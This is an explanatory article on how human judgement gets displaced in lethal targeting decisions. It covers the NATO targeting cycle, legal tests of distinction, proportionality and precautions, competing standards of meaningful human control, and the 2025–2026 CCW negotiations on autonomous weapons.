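# Displacement of human judgement in lethal combat decisions: how it happens and how to detect it

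## How a decision to attack is made, and where judgement sits in it

Human judgement is displaced in lethal combat decisions when the view that the person approving an attack takes of the facts and the law no longer settles whether it goes ahead. The person instead watches, approves or halts a process that otherwise settles the matter. The subject has drawn attention because armed forces increasingly use software to find, rank and recommend targets, while a human still gives the formal approval. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point to reported uses by Israel in Gaza and by both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine. An approval can look the same on paper whether or not judgement has been displaced, so detecting the change requires knowing how the approval was reached.

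Most of that happens in the targeting cycle, the sequence from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result.

### One planned strike

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, works through a routine airstrike in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A pilot in an F-16 drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. The risk to civilians is low as long as everyone keeps to the planned precautions. The example follows the pilot, while the best public guide to the work before take-off is NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which divides the targeting cycle into six phases.

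NATO's political council first approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies, and the commander of the joint force turns political aims into military objectives. Neither decision concerns the compound itself. Intelligence analysts then study an enemy network as a system, work out what it depends on and derive possible targets from that, which can take many months (Ekelhof 2018, *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*). At some point in this work an analyst concludes that the compound matters. Staff then check whether the intelligence is correct and whether the compound does for the enemy what the analyst thinks it does.

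Validation is a separate step, led by operations staff. The commander or a delegate chairs a validation board, where operations, intelligence and legal staff consider whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it. According to Ekelhof, they also consider what would happen if the target were left alone. The legal adviser should take part from the start and can request more intelligence, but only advises; under the NATO manual, the commander is responsible. The air, land, sea and special-operations commands then put validated targets forward for the joint list. This is one form of nomination, which means proposing a particular person, object or place as a target. Either a human or software can nominate a target.

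Next, specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Certified analysts examine what is near the compound and how the weapon type, method and time of attack would change the damage. The commander approves a prioritised list, which is also a formal order to attack the targets on it. That commander or someone lower in the chain of command may have the authority to approve the individual engagement, depending partly on how much civilian harm the staff expect.

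The pilot joins the process late, receiving a package before the flight with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the harm estimate, the recommended weapons, the aim point and the weather forecast. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound and presses the release when the aircraft's computer indicates the moment. The bomb then steers itself by satellite signals. In this weather the pilot will probably never see the target. According to the ICRC article, the pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or carry out a legal analysis at any point in the mission. The pilot relies on superiors to have validated the compound, on the computer for the timing and on the guidance system to steer the bomb. Assessment comes last, and often it can establish only that the bomb hit the right spot until someone collects more evidence of its effects.

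When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff go through much the same steps more quickly, which NATO calls dynamic targeting. A pilot may then take off with little more than the coordinates of an area to patrol, and may attack a target without knowing what type it is. The cycle covers a large part of modern air war but by no means all the killing in a war, because close combat and self-defence fall outside it.

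### Three legal judgements

The people in this chain have to apply three rules of the law of armed conflict, each of which requires a different kind of thinking.

The principle of distinction limits attacks to military objectives, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a proposed target falls into one of these categories. NATO requires positive identification, which means reasonable certainty about the target's function and location. Either can change after the identification is made. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre and abandon a week later, after which local people begin to move back in. Allies also disagree about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. The NATO manual contains a presumption that an object normally in civilian use is not contributing to military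 action. The United States entered a reservation because, in its view, customary law contains no such presumption. Two allied officers with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each following their own country's position.

Once the target is found to be lawful, the commander must assess proportionality by deciding whether the expected civilian losses would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilian losses and military advantage have no common unit. A collateral damage estimate approximates only the civilian losses, and it is meant to "aid and not replace" the commander's judgement. Even when the expected harm falls within a level that superiors approved beforehand, the commander still has to decide whether it would be excessive for this particular target. A paper from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) warns that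 decision software may reduce the assessment to "mere numerical computations". This could happen because the software shows the expected harm as a number, but military advantage is not usually expressed that way.

The third rule, precautions in attack, requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm looks excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time. Applying the rule means deciding whether to check again, wait, use a smaller bomb or stop. The pilot also has a duty to stop, but in the compound strike the pilot is above the cloud, cannot see the ground, and has almost no information that could prompt a cancellation.

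### Weapons that attack and software that advises

Public debate about machines in this process began with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The definition covers weapons already in use. Examples in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) include the missile-defence guns that most navies have carried for decades, missiles that home in on radar, and many loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to hit.

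A decision-support system is software that gives people information or recommendations, which they may accept, change or reject. It may sort intelligence, forecast enemy movements or nominate targets. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, insist on distinguishing these uses, because an objection to software that nominates targets may not apply to software that processes intelligence. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in some uses the software appears to weaken it.

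Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by where they are used in the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons operate only while forces are carrying out the mission, whereas decision support can be used at nearly every stage. The two also differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter attacks the farmer unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms the farmer only if a person accepts the identification and acts on it. The safety case for decision support therefore depends on that person being able and willing to reject a bad output.

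A setting can move a system from one category to the other. The American Patriot air-defence missile system uses the same hardware in two modes. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages without the operator.

People usually describe the human role in an attack as in, on or off the loop. Bode (2025) sets out the usual meanings in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. A person in the loop must authorise the use of force, either by considering specific targets or by choosing from a list. A person on the loop supervises a system that can detect targets and fire on them by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. When humans are off the loop, no one takes part in the attack or oversees it. The US Department of Defense, in a directive quoted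 by Heller (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it.

These labels describe a person's place in the firing process but not what that person decides. The F-16 pilot is in the loop because no bomb falls until the pilot presses the release. Yet the pilot does not decide whether the compound is military, whether the expected harm is excessive or whether another check is worth making. The labels can also understate a person's role. Suppose a ship's officer studies the surrounding air traffic, concludes that only a hostile missile could approach at a certain speed and height, and switches the defensive gun to automatic. The officer is only on the loop when the gun fires, even though every later shot depends on the officer's earlier judgement.

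Bode warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental", reassuring people that someone is in control while having no effect on the decision. She adds that talk of loops focuses attention on the end of the process rather than on earlier work such as preparing the data. Evidence from real operations supports her second point. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that has long analysed military operations, concluded from recent battlefield experience that safeguards focused narrowly on the trigger pull would not protect civilians adequately. Diplomats have tried to improve on the loop labels by demanding "meaningful" human control, but the meaning of that phrase is still disputed.

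### Centre and periphery

Human judgement is central to a decision to attack when a person's own view of the facts and the law determines whether the attack goes ahead. It is peripheral when the person only watches, approves or halts a process that otherwise determines this. Judgement is displaced when it was central to how people made the same decisions before and has since become peripheral.

An analyst might have some drone video, a few intercepted calls and an old map. Lorries arrive at a warehouse every night, and they might be carrying ammunition or flour. The analyst asks for another day of footage, notices that the drivers unload under cover and post a guard, and writes "ammunition store" in a new target file. If the analyst had decided the cargo was flour, there would be no file and no attack. A week later, an officer receives the finished file, with the label, two clear photographs,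 a harm estimate and a recommended bomb. The officer confirms that every field has an entry and signs. The officer outranks the analyst, holds the legal authority and could have refused. But the officer formed no view of what was in the lorries, and any other officer using the same checklist would also have signed.

The analyst's judgement is central here and the officer's is peripheral because of what each of them did, not because of their jobs. The officer's judgement would be central if they opened the raw video, doubted what the file says about the guard and sent the file back, and the analyst's would not be if they only copied a label from software into the file. A useful test is whether a different honest reading of the evidence by that person would have changed what happened. A formal power to refuse isn't enough if the person never has occasion to form a reading.

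How central a person is to the decision can also vary with the legal judgement. A commander may rely entirely on analysts to identify a building (distinction) but still weigh, alone and seriously, whether destroying it justifies the expected deaths (proportionality). A single score for "human involvement" would average the two and hide the difference.

Under these definitions, human judgement can be central to a decision and still be poor. People misread video, and Ekelhof describes the human process as complex and prone to error. She also thinks better technology could increase people's control by giving them a clearer picture of the battlefield. A targeting staff could displace human judgement and make fewer mistakes. Whether fewer mistakes would justify the displacement is a separate question from whether it has happened.

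### The baseline problem

The compound strike needs no artificial intelligence, yet the person who releases the bomb does not decide what to attack. This makes displacement hard to prove. The lone commander who studies the evidence, weighs the law and then fires is an ideal that poorly describes how air forces have worked for decades. Anyone who compares a modern targeting staff with that ideal will find displaced judgement everywhere, including in wars that ended before the current software existed.

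*A Five-Step Legal Assessment in the Joint Targeting Process* (Végh, 2015) traces elaborate targeting procedures through Kosovo, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya. *The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) finds that critical decisions are made at the strategic, operational and tactical levels, and that each level influences the others. Even within a headquarters, people who don't approve attacks do much of the substantive work. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Ekelhof doesn't vouch for this estimate, but it fits her account of where targets come from.

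Computers also contributed to these decisions. In the late 1950s the United States began to run its continental air defence through SAGE, a computer system that turned radar reports into tracks of possible targets and showed operators which defences could reach them. The operators then gave the order. Later, according to CNAS (2021), SAGE could send updates to the shooters with no human in between. By 2018, planners were using one standard program to estimate the effects of weapons and another to estimate collateral damage (Ekelhof, 2018), so a commander who accepted a harm estimate was relying on a computer's calculations.

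Human judgement can be displaced even when no one person ever held control and it was instead spread over many people and sometimes technologies, which Ekelhof calls "distributed control" in the ICRC article. In the compound strike, an analyst decided what the compound was, a board tested the conclusion and a commander accepted the risk. Suppose software now proposes the compound, completes the file and drafts the harm estimate, while the same people hold the same posts and sign the same forms. Control is as widely distributed as before, but if none of those people any longer forms a view that could change the result, their judgement has moved to the periphery. A comparison with the earlier practice will show this change, but a comparison with the ideal commander would not.

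The comparison has to be made task by task. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to automate the analysis of drone video, started from a real problem. Staff could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the incoming video, and analysts spent about 80 per cent of their time looking, counting, characterising what they saw and typing it into spreadsheets. Their superiors considered this a poor use of analysts, and they were surely right about the typing. But when analysts characterise a man on a roof as "armed", or just "carrying something", they are already beginning the judgement of distinction. A baseline that records only that "an analyst reviewed the footage" can't show which of these tasks the software took over.

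It is hard to find out what earlier practice was like. The natural source would be the formal records of decisions and advice that NATO calls for, especially while staff develop targets and when the commander decides, but outsiders rarely see them. The published manuals describe what should happen, so they tend to make the past look more deliberate than it was. US Air Force doctrine, as Ekelhof quotes it, contains a warning that staff absorbed in the daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy", which can happen without any software.

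Targeting practice also changes during a war. NATO members used up their prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. Once that happens, staff have to react to whatever appears, with less time for each target. Someone comparing a software-assisted headquarters in the second month of a war with an all-human one in the first week could easily blame the software for changes caused by running out of prepared targets. A fair baseline uses the same kind of target, the same balance of planned and dynamic strikes and a similar stage of the campaign.

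## What meaningful human control requires

Comparing a headquarters with its own past can show that human judgement has been displaced, but not how much judgement an attack needs. An air force that never gave anyone time to think about a target would show no displacement, because it had no judgement to displace. The usual standard is meaningful human control, the requirement that people have real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. Few participants in the debate reject that requirement as stated, but there is disagreement about what satisfies it.

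### Four standards and how to test them

Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 while pressing the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He worked for Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Wood (2026) recounts in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* that Moyes wanted "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to be the central issue in efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. A general's approval of an air campaign would not meet this demand, because approving the campaign is not the same as controlling each attack in it.

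Article 36 set out some of the requirements in a briefing paper that November. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects the weapon will have there, and why a specific object has been identified as a target. A human has to start the attack by a positive act. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be answerable for the result. Heather Roff and Moyes (2016) later described the case that the standard is meant to exclude, in which a person starts the attack by pressing a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, but has only perfunctory control because they have no clear awareness of what is going on.

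One simple test of human control is to take the file away after an approval and ask the approver why the software flagged the object, what is next to it, and what would have made the attack wrong. Someone who approved the attack automatically will struggle to answer. But a well-briefed officer could pass by reciting the software's reasons, with no way of knowing whether they were true.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a fuller philosophical account in 2018, building on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to whole systems of people and machines and proposed two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the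 people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to appreciate that others can hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking can be tested by changing one relevant fact and keeping everything else the same. For example, an ambulance might be parked beside the building, or the armed guard at the door might turn out to be a night watchman with a torch. If the nomination and the approval do not change, the process does not track that fact. Either the software or a person can notice the change, so a weapon that fires with nobody watching could in principle pass the test, while a team of officers who approve everything would fail it.

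Tracing requires interviews. An auditor works back from the strike, looking for one person who knew both how the software fails and that it was being used. An engineer may know exactly how it fails but not that it was used in the strike, while the commander knows it was used but not how it fails. In that case, the auditor finds no such person, even though many people took part.

Wood thinks the tracking condition is the wrong requirement for control. His example is a smart thermostat that adjusts an office to how warm its owner feels. The owner wears a thick sweater on the day a colleague with a medical condition visits, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague may fall ill. The thermostat did not respond to the moral reason for keeping the room warm. In Wood's view, the owner still controlled it but forgot to think about the colleague. That seems right about the ordinary meaning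 of "control", but the tracking test is still worth running because somebody auditing a targeting process wants to know whether it would have detected the watchman, whether or not that property is called control.

The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons focused on the weapon and did not use the phrase "meaningful human control", although in November 2026 the ICRC called on states to preserve such control. The 2021 position recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on what they target, how long they operate, over what area, how many times they attack, and their use where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene or switch it off. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri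 and Tamburrini, 2026) condenses this into the single condition that decision-makers must be able to assess whether the weapon's design or the situation confines it to legitimate military targets, and to intervene as required.

One of these limits restricts autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains this limit with the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to civilian service before the strike. A tank is much less likely to change its status between the decision and the explosion. Such limits are easy to inspect because most of them appear in the mission order: the target type, the map boundary, the start and end times, and the maximum number of engagements. They allow for human judgement, but an inspector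 who finds them all in place still doesn't know whether anyone exercised it.

In work from 2021, Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, define control by three jobs a person has to do. As a fail-safe actor, the person catches failures that the machine would not correct by itself. As an "accountability attractor", the person is someone others can properly hold responsible. As an enactor of moral agency, the person ensures that a being capable of moral judgement takes the decision to kill.

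The fail-safe role is the easiest to test, since an examiner can give the reviewer a nomination with a known flaw and see whether the reviewer catches it. A name in a log proves very little about accountability. The auditor has to find out whether the named person had the authority to refuse, the time to decide and the information to decide well, because otherwise it would be unfair to blame them. Moral agency is harder to observe, and the best available sign may be whether anyone thought about the particular people who would die, rather than the category the software had put them in.

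### Extending the standard to software that advises

All four standards grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini extend them to decision-support systems. They argue that the standards are still needed there, even though a human always makes the final decision, because time pressure, information overload and incentives from superiors often leave that human unable to verify anything or to disagree, which results in a "procedural façade of control".

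One proposed condition for meaningful human control has four parts. Human decision-makers must be in a position to assess whether the software's perceptual inferences are true. They must be able to form considered and well-informed judgements about its recommendations, and to evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on those inferences and recommendations. They must also be able to filter the information and advice that the software gives them.

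An outsider could look for signs of each part. To assess truth, the reviewer needs access to the source material, such as the raw video, and the skill to interpret it. Considered judgement requires time and some knowledge of where the software goes wrong, and a reviewer who has formed a judgement should be able to give a reason for or against the strike that did not come from the software. To evaluate effects, the reviewer needs to know details such as who sleeps in the building and when. Filtering means being able to set a recommendation aside or send it back without justifying this to a superior every time.

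Amoroso and colleagues' phrase "in a position to" describes the conditions under which people work, so a reviewer with the video, the time and the training could approve every file unread and still satisfy the wording. Their broader argument is about people actually doing the checking, so a full test would look at both the reviewers' working conditions and what they do.

Assessing truth is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Testers can establish that a system is right in, say, 95 per cent of cases, but a reviewer cannot tell from that figure whether the case on the screen is one of the errors. The reasoning of machine-learning systems is often opaque. They also make mistakes that a person would easily avoid, so a human check is valuable, but only if the reviewer looks at the same scene. The word "perceptual" suits software that picks out a rocket launcher in an image better than software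 that rates a man as a likely fighter from his phone records. The second kind infers something nobody could see in a picture, so a reviewer would need other evidence, such as an independent source, to check it.

Checking also takes time, which Amoroso and colleagues illustrate with nuclear early warning. A missile usually hits less than 30 minutes after launch. Software might report a launch sooner than human analysts would, but somebody has to verify the report because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Verifying it may use up all the extra time that leaders would have had to think.

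The three authors propose meeting the condition with interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches reviewers to doubt the system as well as operate it. They want a treaty to contain these measures and consider national military manuals second best.

### One warehouse, different verdicts

Suppose that software now writes the target file for the warehouse from the earlier example, where lorries arrive every night. It has matched the night traffic, the covered unloading and the guard to a pattern from earlier ammunition stores. An officer receives the file with these reasons, two photographs, a harm estimate and a proposal for a single bomb at three in the morning. The officer has trained on the software, knows that it tends to confuse food depots with ammunition stores, and has full authority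 to refuse. But the raw video is on another network, and the officer has many more files to review before the shift ends. The officer reads the page, thinks about the people who might be inside, and approves the strike, although the lorries were in fact carrying flour.

| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Partly met | The officer acted, answers for the decision and knew why the building came up, but knew little about its surroundings |
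| Tracking | Failed | The file would have looked the same with either cargo |
| Tracing | Met | The officer understood the software's weakness and accepted responsibility |
| ICRC limits on area, time and number of attacks | Met | One building, one moment, one bomb |
| ICRC limit to objects military by nature | Failed | A warehouse is military only through its use |
| Fail-safe role | Failed | The officer had no means of catching the error |
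| Accountability role | Open to dispute | The officer could have refused, but could not have found out the truth in the time available |
| Moral agency role | Arguably met | A person considered the deaths before approving |
| Condition for decision support | Failed | The officer could not check what the lorries were carrying |

The ICRC wrote its limits for weapons that choose their own targets, so applying them here goes beyond their intended use. A strike that a person has approved will nearly always meet the limits on area and time, because someone has already fixed the place and the hour. The result for tracing is more troubling, because on a strict reading the condition is met even though the officer knew about the flour problem and could do nothing with that knowledge. One could reply that real understanding includes knowing whether the weakness applies to this case, but then the tracing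 condition starts to become the fail-safe test.

The officer's judgement played little part in this story, since another trained officer with the same page and the same queue would very likely have approved too. Tracing, accountability and the limits on area and time are therefore poor ways to detect displacement, though they may have other merits. The fail-safe test and the condition for decision support come much closer to detecting it, because they concern whether the officer could have found the fact that should have stopped the bomb.

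The opposite can also happen. An officer studies an empty stretch of desert, confirms that the only radars there belong to the enemy's air defence, and launches a munition that will circle for an hour and dive on any radar that switches on. No one approves the particular radar it hits. The strike meets the ICRC's limits and can be traced to a person who understood the weapon. Whether it meets Article 36's standard depends on whether the whole hour counts as one "individual attack". The officer's judgement was central because it determined what the munition could hit, although it was complete before the attack began.

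### What the judgement is for

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher who works on military ethics, argued in *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023) that people who call for human control often fail to say what they want it for. The purposes she identifies include safety, responsibility, dignity and institutional stability, and how control should be arranged depends on which purpose it serves. This explains much of the disagreement in the table.

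If the purpose of human control is safety, the human is there to reduce mistakes, and human judgement should have a role only to the extent that it does so. The relevant evidence is how the error rate of people and software together compares with that of either alone. If reviewers rejected more correct nominations than false ones, a commander who cared only about safety would have a reason to remove them.

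Responsibility requires different evidence. It must show that someone knew enough and was free enough to be fairly held to account, even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the machine. One such person per strike may be sufficient, and it could be the commander instead of the reviewer.

People who appeal to dignity usually mean that killing someone wrongs them if no human has considered them as a person. No level of accuracy resolves this concern. A judgement that a designer made two years earlier does not resolve it either, because the designer could not have been considering the particular person killed. On this view, a human must judge individuals close to the time of the attack. Much ordinary warfare does not meet this demanding standard. Artillery crews, for example, have long fired on positions without knowing who was there.

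Institutional stability concerns the organisation more than any individual strike. An army whose officers only approve the software's recommendations may, over the years, lose the people who know how to judge a target without it. It may also weaken the chain of command that civilian control of the military depends on. An auditor assessing institutional stability would look at careers, training and what happens when the software is down.

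The purposes of human control can conflict. Respecting dignity requires slow attention to each person, but less human involvement might in some cases be safer. A finding that a headquarters "has meaningful human control" therefore means little unless the person reporting it says which purpose they had in mind. Safety and dignity are the more useful guides for detecting displacement, because both require someone to engage with the particular case.

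### Too vague, or impossible to meet

Critics have long complained that meaningful human control is too vague a concept to apply. Wood points out that its best-known advocates often did not specify what it would look like in practice. He adds that, five years after the phrase appeared, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that policymakers and designers still lacked a detailed theory of it. But he grants that researchers have refined the concept a great deal since then.

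Defenders can add that the law of armed conflict already depends on open terms. Armies apply the standards of "excessive" civilian harm and "feasible" precautions, though nobody has reduced either to a formula. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wrote in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the idea's imprecision had helped it win broad support, and she proposed existing humanitarian law as a minimum for interpreting it. But courts, military manuals and decades of argument over real strikes have given "excessive" some content, and meaningful human control has little of this behind it. The vagueness is a serious problem for a treaty because each government can interpret the phrase to fit its present practice. It matters less to an auditor, who can choose one of the tests and state which one.

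Another objection is that the concept sets an impossible standard. Wood argues that some versions amount to "bans in disguise". If control requires a human to oversee the system while it operates, a weapon that no one can recall after launch fails by definition, however carefully its users prepared. He argues instead that people can establish control in advance by setting the parameters of use, restricting where and when they deploy the system, and tying each deployment to a distinct human decision. He distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from systems onto which users offload it, and holds that the first kind can be under meaningful control even after users lose the ability to intervene.

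Campaigners have an answer to the charge of "disguise". Moyes introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" as part of an effort to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so a definition that excludes them does what he intended. Nobody hid that aim, although this does not show that a prohibition would be wise.

Wood's reply seems strong for the radars in the desert, where someone can make the important judgement beforehand. It is weaker when the question is whether a particular man is a fighter, because nobody can settle that in advance by configuring a machine. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and try to obey the law. That is reasonable for a philosopher asking what control could be, but an auditor cannot assume it, because much of the job is finding out whether the good faith is real.

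The charge of impossibility can also be based on past practice. In a 2015 primer on the concept, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre cautioned against a standard so strict that weapons already in common use would fail it. The F-16 pilot above the clouds would fail most of the tests here if the auditor examined only the pilot. The same strike does much better once the auditor includes the analyst, the validation board and the commander. The standard is therefore achievable if it applies to the people who together decide on an attack, rather than only to the last person in line. Some writers would go further and use the term "meaningful human command" instead.

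### What governments have written

Governments have mostly avoided the word "meaningful". The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012, revised in 2023), requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Wood lists some of the related requirements in the 2023 version: trained operators must find the system readily understandable, it must give transparent feedback on its status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement need not mean manual control. It said an officer who decides how, where and why to use a weapon may have exercised enough judgement.

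The directive's wording may be too flexible to serve as a test. An inspector can check whether operators understand the display, but "appropriate" has no threshold below which a commander has clearly broken the rule. The directive also governs weapons, so it largely excludes software that only proposes targets for a person to approve. By November 2026 the Pentagon had set up its own working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

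A dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, involved a similar distinction between weapons and advice. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to give up its exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The weapons exception did not cover decision support in which a person approves each target.

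The British formula is "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that this could mean real-time supervision, or control through parameters people set beforehand. "Involvement" is the weakest of the terms in use, because a person can be involved in a decision without judging or controlling anything, as the officer with the checklist was.

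Diplomats at the UN combined several of these terms. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2023, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the treaty's members asked a group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts came to use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suspects that some states had come to see "meaningful human control" as too political, and thinks the new phrase continues the same idea.

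The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) states that such judgement and control is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. The measures that states "should" take include having a human assess the legal obligations and having users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and people must be able to deactivate it in time or it must neutralise itself. States should also do what they can to prevent automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice when available evidence shows it to be wrong. Much of this resembles the ICRC's limits, and an inspector could check it in the same way, but the draft gives no measure or threshold for automation bias.

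Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in Geneva that March, welcomed the draft's provisions on understandable interfaces and training. The coalition regards users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of meaningful human control. That understanding is close to half of what the tracing condition requires.

Later versions dropped parts of the December wording. In August 2026 the ICRC was still urging states to keep the July version's detailed measures on human judgement and control, and objected that the restriction to objects military by nature had already been removed. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September. According to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, the text no longer included wording on human control and on protection. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with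 Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was less critical, saying that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### The Geneva conference and decision support

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to begin those negotiations. The treaty's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Early on Saturday 21 November, they agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that they left open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

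Support for a treaty was broad. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, included states that were only open to negotiating one. In October a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy but not the United Kingdom, had called for a strict negotiating mandate.

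The United States and Russia were the main opponents. American delegates preferred voluntary norms, while Russian delegates raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. Before the conference, Israel had also resisted a timetable for a binding instrument, according to Bot Mutiny.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. The account is partisan but detailed, and appeared in a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty on AI weapons. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a much weaker commitment to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation reportedly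 objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. No treaty will be available as a standard for human judgement before 2028, and there may not be one then either.

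Even a binding version might not apply to the software that nominates targets. The December 2025 draft covered systems that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". Approving each strike is such an intervention, so the draft did not cover ordinary decision support.

The definition the experts adopted in September is somewhat looser. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating the system. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Without that phrase, a sensor or an analytical program in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply one with data.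 States might then have to review its legality as they would a weapon's. Sari finds it unclear whether the experts intended this.

On that reading, the definition could cover decision support software in a network that can also fire without a person. The word "capable" may extend it to systems whose operators have left the automatic mode switched off, as Patriot crews do when they run the system manually. It would not cover software that can only send a file to an officer. Decision support may fit better in the separate forum that UN members have opened on military uses of AI, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) discusses.

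The December draft did not specify how much thought an intervention requires, so a system falls outside its scope whether an officer spends an hour on the raw video or clicks "approve" without reading. A headquarters could therefore take an autonomous process outside the rules by adding a signature, which is the case that Article 36 set out to exclude in 2013.

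## When software chooses what the human sees

An officer may review a target file thoroughly and honestly yet have little influence over whom the force attacks, because software may already have chosen which file to produce and what to put in it. Software can displace human judgement in this way even when no one is careless, rushed or too trusting.

### From raw data to a file

Suppose an air force wants to find the people who run an armed group's supplies in a city. It has far more drone video, phone records, radio intercepts and patrol reports than its analysts can review. A man who drives a van appears somewhere in this material.

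Software first fuses the sources, which means working out which records concern the same person or object. Wood and colleagues describe one such product, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Much of this is uncontroversial. If two cameras follow the same lorry, the map should show one lorry. But the software also links two phones to the van driver, and because his cousin has been using one of them since spring, it attributes the cousin's calls to the driver. By making that link, the software determines whose behaviour the officer will later assess, which is already part of the judgement of distinction.

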